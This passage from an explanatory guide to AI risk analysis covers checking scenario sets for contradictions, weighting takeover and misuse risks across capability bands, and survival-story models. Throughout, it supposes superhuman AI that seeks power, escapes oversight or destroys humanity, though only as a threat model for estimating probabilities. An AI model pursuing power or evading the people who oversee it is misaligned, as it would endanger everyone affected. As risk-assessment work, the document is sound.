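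Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more practical objection by asking why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This one example shows that a useful defence may not exist even when the technology for it does, though it can't show that defences always come late. Someone also has to pay for the defence and get people to use it.

*AI 2027* is therefore consistent if all the superhuman systems are on the same side. But its ending then also depends on no independent developer having trustworthy AI close enough to the frontier to matter. A reader who finds that unlikely should find the ending unlikely too.

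To test for this contradiction, the analyst picks the date of the attack and lists the best AI each side can use, who controls it, and what each side has had time to install. If the defender has older tools than the attacker, the analyst has to explain why. The test also catches the opposite mistake, such as a scenario set in 2030 in which a hospital has excellent AI security but criminals still use software from 2026.

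### Adding up risks from different worlds

Suppose a ministry's risk register contains two entries. The first is two decades of gradual job losses from 2030, which could cause serious unrest. The second is a takeover by superhuman AI, which the ministry expects to exist by 2031. An analyst estimates a 10 per cent chance of unrest if AI improves slowly and a 15 per cent chance of takeover if it improves quickly. These estimates can't be added to give a total risk of 25 per cent, because AI can't improve both slowly and quickly over the same years.

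The two entries might still be compatible if jobs disappear slowly for some reason other than weak AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's economic effects would take decades even if AI methods improved very quickly, because it takes time to turn methods into products and for people and organisations to change how they work. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

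The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects a profound jump in capabilities within 2 to 10 years and argues that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling the appeal to slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that even one job requires judgement and skills that people pick up at work and that current AI can't acquire, and that billions of copies of an AI that could learn this way and pool what they learned would be far more useful.

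If Patel is right, two decades of slow job losses would be evidence that AI had not become superhuman, and the ministry would have to treat its two entries as alternatives. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both could happen. Electrification supports their view, since factory owners were slow to benefit from a technology that already worked. But a superhuman AI, unlike an electric motor, could presumably help to redesign the factory.

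The ministry should therefore compare the capability its scenarios assume, rather than their effects. In the Government Office for Science's 2026 set, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 out of 5 for capability. Unemployment reaches recession levels in one but stays stable in the other because laws, habits and computing shortages keep more people at work. To compare two scenarios, the analyst draws one line showing the capability of the best AI in each year and places both scenarios on it. If they assume different levels of capability in the same year, they cannot both happen.

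### Early events that change what comes later

An early disaster could prevent a later one or help to cause it. Suppose that in one scenario a group uses a partial system to start an epidemic that kills a million people in 2028, and in another a superhuman AI takes over in 2033. Governments might respond to the epidemic by shutting down the largest data centres, and the superhuman AI would then not be built. Or they might rush to build better AI for vaccines and surveillance, and give it more control than they otherwise would have.

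Past disasters are only a loose guide to how governments would respond to one caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 Flash Crash, after which new rules paused trading when prices moved too sharply, but automated trading continued. Yudkowsky points out that Covid-19 didn't end gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, although nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic. Both cases suggest that governments often restrict a practice or leave it alone, and rarely abandon a whole technology. An AI disaster with a million deaths and an undisputed cause might provoke a much stronger reaction.

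A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose superhuman AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if there is no disaster. There is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster first, and half of such disasters would stop development. The chance of superhuman AI becomes:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.54

The estimate falls from 60 to 54 per cent. An analyst who assumed that every disaster would stop development would get 48 per cent, and one who ignored the connection between disasters and development would stay at 60.

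Development may also slow without stopping for good. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as the industry runs short of computing power and good data. The Government Office for Science warns that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough later. If a government closed its AI safety institute during the slowdown, the danger might even increase.

Strong AI could end some of the risks from weaker systems by producing vaccines quickly and repairing insecure software. But as the leading companies advance, older models also reach more people. In Transformation Economy, open-weight systems are about 18 months behind the best ones and still help attackers a great deal. With that delay, a hacking ability that only two companies' systems had in January 2029 would be available to anyone with a suitable computer by the middle of 2030.

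For each later scenario, the analyst should list what it depends on, such as chips, investors, willing developers and public trust, then check which of these would survive the earlier event. If a government shuts down the data centres in 2028, a scenario with a takeover in 2033 has to include the date when someone builds new ones.

### Remedies that work against each other

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They want governments to prepare society to withstand harm and to help people use AI widely. Narayanan summarises this policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

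*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) mainly criticises nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient. The basic techniques are public, and rivals can match the best systems within months. To keep restrictions effective, governments would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps research itself. A discovery that made training much cheaper could still make the restrictions ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

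Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen many separate defences. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, they recommend checking orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

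The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their account of risk. He thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't anticipate, and he would let governments block the release of some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their view of jobs depends on how slowly organisations change, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change.

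This reply makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position consistent but exposes a weakness, because most defenders are organisations, which often adopt new technology slowly. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need two years to approve and install new security software. A policy of resilience therefore depends on speeding up the slow adoption that they expect. They partly accept this, since they call for public investment and admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work.

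People who expect superhuman AI tend to worry more about the leading systems. Kokotajlo says it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to have the wrong goals, but the most powerful ones must have the right goals. He compares this to murder, which societies control by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He wants international regulation of advanced AI development.

Each remedy looks different if the other side is right about capability:

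| Remedy | If people keep control of AI | If AI becomes superhuman and seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and wide access | Defenders get the same tools as attackers. Harm may rise while slow organisations catch up | Clean air and secure software still help. Many more people can build or release a dangerous system |
| Restrictions on the most capable systems | Defenders gain a few months. Power concentrates in a few companies, and governments may keep extending their controls | Fewer developers can make a fatal mistake, and they have more time to avoid one. If the permitted system is dangerous, it may have no rival |

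Neither remedy is clearly better in both columns. Restriction has a serious drawback even in the superhuman column, which is Buterin's main worry. Buterin wants to slow superhuman AI, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced chips, but he also wants several developers to stay close to the frontier so that none can dominate. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI is a bad plan and that hostility to open models is risky.

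People can also support a policy while rejecting the assumption behind it. The essay *AI is not normal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. An analyst therefore can't infer from someone's preferred policy how capable they expect AI to be.

The clearest test of each measure is whether it would still help if the other side were right. Narayanan and Kapoor already sort some measures this way. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, one of their four groups of measures helps whatever path AI takes, and another helps only if people keep control. Checking orders for genetic material passes the test because it makes an attack harder for both a terrorist and a rogue AI. Publishing the parameters of the best model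 fails because, although it helps defenders if AI is a tool, it would let anyone run a copy of a superhuman model whose goals nobody has checked.

### How the British government checked its scenarios

These tests compare two or three scenarios at a time. An analyst who needs a whole set can look for contradictions before writing any of the stories, as the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) did. The office began this earlier set in 2023, before the AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts. It worked in five steps:

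1. It listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. It gave each of the five two extreme outcomes for 2030. Access, for example, could be open, or large technology companies could control it. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
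4. Experts voted for the combinations that would make a diverse and interesting set, and the office chose five.
5. It turned these into stories and replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

Judging pairs of uncertainties is much easier than judging 32 five-part futures. Five uncertainties form ten pairs with four combinations each, so the experts answer 40 short questions, such as whether high capability fits with open access. Ruling out one combination removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can take any of 2³ = 8 forms. A few such judgements can therefore account for all 19 deletions.

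Experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because the best systems would need money and computing power that few companies have. They thought low capability fitted best with open access, since everyone else would catch up. But two of the five final scenarios ignore these pairings:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
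| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combines high capability with open access and describes how that could happen. Chip shortages hold back the large companies. Meanwhile, open-source developers, some of whom have left those companies, combine several narrow systems into capable agents that need less computing power. The large companies lag by only a few weeks, but attackers already have the tools. An analyst should therefore delete a combination only if nobody can explain how it would come about, not just because it is surprising.

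The Government Office for Science calls the method's two-outcome choices "unrealistically binary". The experts voted for variety, so the five scenarios aren't the five most likely futures, and the office deliberately left out mostly favourable ones. The result also depends on which uncertainties the analyst separates. In 2026, the office split job losses from adoption so that readers wouldn't confuse how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would make 64 combinations.

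### A grid small enough to do by hand

The same check works with three uncertainties. Suppose an analyst wants to describe January 2030 and makes three invented assumptions:

- If superhuman AI arrives by then, it first runs in January 2029.
- Open-weight models match it after 18 months, in July 2030.
- Defenders can use it from the start, but need two years to install new defences, which takes them to January 2031.

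Access is "open" if anyone can download the best system in existence and "restricted" otherwise. Defence is "strong" if it stops most attacks by that system.

| Capability | Access | Defence | Decision for January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Restricted | Weak | Keep. Few people have the best AI, but someone could steal it and many hospitals are unprotected |
| Partial | Restricted | Strong | Keep. Developers let defenders use the best AI first |
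| Partial | Open | Weak | Keep. This resembles Open Frontier |
| Partial | Open | Strong | Keep. Defenders make better use of the free tools than attackers do |
| Superhuman | Restricted | Weak | Keep. The danger comes from the AI itself or the people who control it |
| Superhuman | Restricted | Strong | Delete. Defenders won't finish until January 2031 |
| Superhuman | Open | Weak | Delete. Open models won't catch up until July 2030 |
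| Superhuman | Open | Strong | Delete. Open models and defences both come too late |

Five of the eight combinations remain. The deletion of restricted superhuman AI with strong defences is the easiest to challenge. An air filter installed in 2027 would also work against a pathogen from 2030, so that combination might be possible in a country that had prepared early. A leak of the best model would make open access with weak defences possible, but not open access with strong defences, because those defences would still be a year away. The Government Office for Science suggests testing plans against shocks, including a security breach that makes the leading company's models public.

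### Contradictions that disappear on a timeline

Some combinations that are impossible in January 2030 become likely a few months later. In July 2030, open models catch up and anyone can run a superhuman system, but the new defences won't be ready until January 2031. For those six months, attackers have superhuman AI while most defenders still use older tools. The combination that looked like an error in Buterin's sense now describes a dangerous but temporary period. If the best model leaked in January 2030, that period would last a year.

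The timeline also makes the two remedies easier to combine. If governments delayed the open release by six months and defenders kept to their schedule, the gap would close. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, but they don't think restrictions can hold for long. The delay would achieve little if it also kept the new system from hospitals and power companies, because they would then start their two years of work later.

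Several other scenarios conflict only if they are assumed to happen at the same time. Gradual job losses can continue for a few years before superhuman AI arrives, or for two decades if the breakthrough comes late enough. Augmented Growth can have both dangerous AI incidents and a security score of 5 out of 5 because the incidents come first and push developers to improve. The Government Office for Science expects that the future could move from one of its scenarios into another.

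Other scenarios contradict each other whatever order their events happen in. A permanent worldwide halt in 2028 rules out a takeover by a new superhuman AI in 2033. An AI can't control every defence in the world while independent defenders are stopping it. In such cases, the analyst has to drop one scenario or keep both as alternatives, each with its own probability.

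## Estimating risk over a spread of capability levels

An analyst who has kept several capability levels as alternatives can still put a single figure on a risk. The method is to estimate the risk at each level, multiply it by the probability of that level, and add up the results. With the three bands:

total risk = (p₁ × r₁) + (p₂ × r₂) + (p₃ × r₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the highest band AI reaches by a chosen date is partial, human-level or superhuman, respectively. They must add up to 100 per cent. The r values are conditional risks. For example, r₃ is the probability of the harm if AI becomes superhuman by that date.

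### Two spreads and two risks

The numbers in this example are invented. They cover the ten years to the end of 2036, with one spread for someone who expects fast progress (F) and one for someone who expects slow progress (S).

| | Partial | Human-level | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under spread F | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Probability under spread S | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Takeover risk if AI gets this far | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
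| Misuse risk if AI gets this far | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The misuse risk is lowest in the superhuman band because the example assumes that defenders would use superhuman AI to stop most attacks by people. The takeover risk under spread F is:

(0.3 × 0.2%) + (0.4 × 2%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 3.86%

The same sum gives the other totals:

| | Spread F | Spread S |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 3.86% | 1.14% |
| Misuse | 1.05% | 1.10% |

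Takeover risk is more than three times as high under F as under S, while misuse risk hardly changes. Two people who accept the same conditional risks but disagree about the pace of AI will therefore disagree about takeover risk, though they can still roughly agree about misuse risk.

Misuse risk is stable here only because the conditional risks are close together in the bands that hold most of the probability. If they were identical in all three bands, the spread wouldn't affect the total. If superhuman AI helped attackers more than defenders, and the misuse risk in that band were 5 per cent, the totals would be 2.4 per cent under F and about 1.3 per cent under S.

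The example also shows why an analyst shouldn't plan only for the most likely band. Under F that is the human-level band, where the takeover risk is 2 per cent, so the analyst would underestimate the total risk of 3.86 per cent by almost half. The superhuman band has a probability of only 30 per cent but contributes 3 percentage points of that total. Even under S, where its probability is 5 per cent, it contributes 0.5 of the 1.14 percentage points.

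An analyst can use the formula to find out which guesses affect the total most. Under F, doubling the takeover risk in the superhuman band adds 3 points to the total, while doubling it in the partial band adds 0.06. Unfortunately, the superhuman band also has the least evidence.

### Time spent in each band

The formula treats each band as a destination, but a world that reaches superhuman AI in 2032 has passed through the lower bands first, and something could have gone wrong on the way. Yearly risks make this easier to count. If a harm has the same probability r in each year, its probability over T years is:

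1 − (1 − r)^T

A yearly risk of 0.2 per cent gives 0.4 per cent over two years and 2 per cent over ten. Slower progress therefore increases the total expected harm from partial systems, because people live with them for longer.

The next example, also invented, compares two paths through the same ten years. On the fast path, AI spends two years in the partial band, three in the human-level band and five in the superhuman band. On the slow path, it stays in the partial band throughout.

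| | Yearly misuse risk | Yearly takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Human-level | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Superhuman | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Ten years, fast path** | **1.8%** | **10.5%** |
| **Ten years, slow path** | **2.0%** | **0.2%** |

To get the totals, the analyst multiplies the chances of getting through each year safely. For misuse on the fast path, that is 0.998² × 0.997³ × 0.999⁵, or about 98.2 per cent, which leaves a risk of 1.8 per cent. The analyst then calculates the weighted sum over paths instead of bands. If the fast path has a 30 per cent chance and the slow path 70 per cent, the takeover risk is about 3.3 per cent.

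The weakest assumption here is that the yearly risk stays constant within a band. The danger may be greatest in the months after AI gains a new ability, before anyone has prepared for it. An analyst who expects this can assign a higher risk to the first year in each band than to later years.

### Where a spread comes from

The probabilities for the bands have to come from forecasts, and the best-known forecasts differ by decades. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*.

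| Source | What it forecasts | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
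| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around 2027 as the most likely date, with later medians |

The survey figures come from Sarma and colleagues, the panel figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the Metaculus figures from the site's list of questions.

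The panel's date of 2050 is a midpoint that assumes most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance, which implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and a smaller one by 2036.

Most forecasts have moved earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 by early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report gave a date of about 2050, and analysts who put newer data into similar models get dates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift across these forecasts a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods are probably less independent than they claim, since forecasters read the same news about the same models. The AI Impacts median also can't be precise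 to within two or three years if it moved 13 years in one.

Every method has known biases. Studies of past predictions have found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the forecast, though the studies had little data. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but that may not carry over to an event without precedent. Its questions also need checkable criteria, which usually describe something narrower and easier than what most people mean by AGI, so its dates are likely to be early.

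A central date isn't yet a spread. For that, the analyst needs two probabilities for the same year: the chance that AI has reached at least the human-level band (A) and the chance that it has become superhuman (B). Then:

- P(partial) = 1 − A
- P(human-level) = A − B
- P(superhuman) = B

In spread F, A is 70 per cent and B is 30 per cent; in spread S, A is 30 per cent and B is 5 per cent. Someone who trusts Metaculus would choose a spread closer to F for 2036, and someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would choose one closer to S.

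The subtraction can also reveal that an analyst has combined estimates based on different assumptions, which is a common mistake. For example, taking 20 per cent for human-level AI from a cautious source and 30 per cent for superhuman AI from an enthusiastic one gives the human-level band a probability of −10 per cent. Both numbers should come from the same source or from people who share the same assumptions.

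### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

The AI Impacts survey contains the clearest evidence that wording matters. Its median was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is far larger than the 14-year gap between the survey's 2047 and the Metaculus figure of 2033. Part of it makes sense, because automating all labour also requires companies to put the machines to work. But Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of one definition can still shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is about as large as the gap between the survey and Metaculus.

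Even a single term can refer to two capability bands. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The first description fits the superhuman band and the second fits the human-level band. An analyst who goes only by the term might assign the 2047 date to the wrong band.

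Forecasters may also be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system to have a capability, the wide use of that capability, and large effects on society. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The spread should describe when the capability first exists, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. The speed of adoption then belongs in the conditional risks.

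Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both set demanding targets, and the AI Futures Project's is among the most demanding in the table. Yet the AI Futures Project expects AI to reach its target about two decades before the institute's experts expect AI to reach theirs. In 2025 the institute also asked its experts how likely AI was by 2040 to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. That question leaves little room for confusion about words, but a quarter of the experts said 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

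An analyst should therefore translate the forecasts into the same bands, then keep the remaining disagreement. Averaging F and S gives a takeover risk of 2.5 per cent, which neither side believes. It is more useful to report both figures, 1.1 and 3.9 per cent, and explain that they differ because the two sides expect AI to improve at different speeds.

### A plateau as a layer of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the problem up differently. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which can happen in four ways:

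- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each is a layer of safety, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability is:

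P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here f₁ is the chance that the technical plateau fails, f₂ is the chance that the cultural plateau fails if the technical one has failed, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's estimates of how likely each layer is to hold:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
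| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each layer as the pessimist, and estimates a risk 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces serious problems, so strong optimism isn't reasonable and the risk is at least 5 per cent. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity must put the chance that alignment or oversight works at 75 per cent to get the risk down to 5 per cent.

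In this model, limited capability is a form of protection, but the weighted sum includes the risks that remain when capability is limited. If only superhuman AI counts as extremely powerful, spread F gives a 70 per cent chance of a plateau. Multiplying the remaining 30 per cent by a conditional risk of 10 per cent gives a risk of 3 per cent. The weighted sum was 3.86 per cent because it also included takeovers by less capable systems.

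Cappelen and colleagues can answer that "extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, so any system that could do this is already past the plateau. They also think AI at roughly human level might be powerful enough. Their definition makes the model consistent, but an analyst then has to know how much capability such a threat requires before estimating the chance of a plateau. With the weighted sum, the analyst doesn't have to choose a single threshold.

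The two methods also cover different time spans. Hawthorne and his co-authors consider a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. A 70 per cent chance that AI stays partial until 2036 is almost no guide to whether it will stay so until the year 4000. Tiny risks also add up over thousands of years. A yearly risk of 0.01 per cent becomes about 10 per cent over a thousand years and 26 per cent over three thousand. This is one reason Cappelen and colleagues doubt oversight. They also expect periods when AI's new abilities temporarily get ahead of the methods for controlling it, and a single such period could be enough to destroy humanity.

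The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the method overestimates the risk if the list of survival stories is incomplete. His example is a world where many superhuman AIs hold each other in check, so that none can destroy humanity even though most have the wrong goals. Adding an "other" category doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't thought of.

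He concludes that the survival method gives an upper limit on the risk. Listing the ways AI could destroy humanity gives a lower limit, because that list is bound to be incomplete too. He recommends using both. If the destruction stories add up to 3 per cent and the survival stories leave 6 per cent, the risk should lie between them. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong.

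Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle and would accept a fifth story about many AIs. They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered most of the reasons for staying away. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of civilisations surviving superhuman AI. A fifth story with a 40 per cent chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed would cut the moderate optimist's risk estimate from 6.25 to 3.75 per cent.

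The limits also hold only if the estimates behind them are sound. An analyst who greatly exaggerates one destruction story will get a "lower limit" that is too high. If the estimates are sound, the weighted sum is usually closer to a lower limit, because it includes only the harms the analyst has thought of.

### Estimating the conditional risks

The r values are harder to find than the probabilities of the bands. For misuse, analysts can build them from smaller parts. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds, then by the harm from a success. With invented numbers, 20 attempts a year that each have a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a million people give a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent. If better AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled their chance of success, the risk would rise to about 1.2 per cent.

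Jackson and colleagues also report on a 2026 workshop at which 22 experts discussed the evidence for such numbers, and every source had problems. Benchmarks show whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Records of real incidents seldom show how much AI contributed. If most attackers come to use AI, it will also be hard to establish a baseline for what they could have done without it.

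That leaves expert judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect from people who understand both AI and the field in question. Some researchers use language models instead, and the models' estimates can correlate well with those of human experts. But this is circular, because the models would be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of expert judgement. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

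| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks |
| Pragmatic precautions | More than 10% from five risks, and more than 5% from all 24 |

The highest-ranked risk was AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent under business as usual. These figures are much higher than the invented ones above, partly because the threshold is lower. A financial crash that cost $100 billion would count even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

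They aren't conditional risks either, because business as usual describes what governments and companies do and doesn't fix how capable AI becomes. Each answer therefore already includes the expert's own capability spread. Of two experts who both say 10 per cent, one may think the risk is 10 per cent however capable AI becomes, while the other may think superhuman AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, with a 33 per cent risk if it does and none otherwise. If an analyst uses their answer as r₃ under spread F, the superhuman band contributes 3 points, which is too low for the second expert because this counts the chance of superhuman AI twice. To get conditional risks, the survey question has to state a capability level.

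A survey can cover only risks that someone has already imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. An analyst who relies on history alone counts only the last group. Superhuman AI has not yet caused any catastrophes, so that analyst would estimate its risk as zero.

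Their remedy is for one team to write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the process gradually moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. American terrorism insurance already works somewhat like this. In one exercise, the government gave insurers the exact time, street corner and wind direction for an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and asked them to estimate their losses.

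Carpenter and colleagues start from a simple insurance model, in which the total loss over a period t is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a catastrophe happens on average once in 200 years and costs $400 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. The hard part is estimating the distribution of Z, because an underwriter has to know what kind of disaster to price.

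They want the writers and the underwriters to stay independent. That seems wise, because someone who has spent a month on a frightening story may find it hard to admit it is very unlikely. Detail can also lower an estimate, since underwriters can look for where the plan would fail or someone would stop it. The process gives analysts better questions, but it can't show that the underwriters' probabilities are right.

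### Capability and defence are connected

The earlier example used the same conditional risks for both spreads, which assumes that the world's defences are equally good however quickly AI arrives. Jackson and colleagues criticise current models for a similar fault, because most describe a single attack against defenders who never adapt.

The 2 per cent takeover risk in the human-level band might be an average. Say it is 0.5 per cent where defences are strong and 5.5 per cent where they are weak, and that strong defences have a 70 per cent chance:

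(0.7 × 0.5%) + (0.3 × 5.5%) = 2%

If AI improves quickly, companies have less time to prepare, and the chance of strong defences might fall to 40 per cent. The conditional risk then rises to 3.5 per cent, and the total takeover risk under spread F rises from 3.86 to 4.46 per cent, even though capability is the same in both cases. The analyst should therefore re-estimate the conditional risks for each spread, taking into account when AI enters each band.

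The layers in the survival model are connected too. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' stories, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. In this story, better oversight makes a cultural plateau, such as a research ban, less likely. An analyst who estimates the four layers separately will therefore get the wrong answer.

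Modelling every correlation between parameters is impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Most models assume that parameters are independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. It is often better to include only a few parameters and think carefully about how they relate.

### False precision

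The total of 3.86 per cent is calculated from round guesses, so it shouldn't be read as precise to two decimal places. If every conditional risk could be three times too high or too low, the total under F could be anywhere from 1.3 to 11.6 per cent. It would be better to report it as "between 1 and 12 per cent", or just "a few per cent".

Participants in the workshop doubted that complicated models are worthwhile when the data are so poor, because each extra parameter is another guess and the result can depend heavily on the worst one. They thought that combining several weak sources might at least give the right order of magnitude. An analyst can test how much the result depends on each input by changing one at a time. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input doesn't matter much.

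Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. The models may give different estimates of a risk but still rank the possible precautions in the same order, which is often enough to make a decision. Agreement is weaker evidence if every model relies on the same experts. These models also can't be tested against past events, as flood models can, because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

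### Counting the same harm twice

In the first example, the risk under spread F is 3.86 per cent for takeover and 1.05 per cent for misuse, which add up to 4.91 per cent. But a coup in which a general uses AI to make himself permanent dictator counts as both, so adding the risks counts it twice. If such coups account for 0.3 percentage points of each risk, the chance of at least one of the two harms is about 4.6 per cent.

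With more categories, the error can become absurd. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, and 24 times 5 per cent is 120 per cent. Treating the risks as independent avoids an impossible total but still gives at least:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

That would be the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, and it is far too high if many of the 24 categories describe the same events. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". But even if the categories overlapped as much as possible, the experts' figures would imply a total above 10 per cent, because five of the risks exceed that level on their own. The survey is useful for comparing risks, but an analyst can't get a total from it without knowing how much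 the categories overlap.

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to sort outcomes by something that can have only one value, such as the first event to kill a million people. An analyst can then assign that event one main cause and record any others as contributing factors. Precautions can be double counted too. If the analyst assumed that monitoring would catch most rogue systems when estimating the conditional takeover risk, they shouldn't reduce the total again for monitoring.

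## Choosing actions and triggers that hold across the spread

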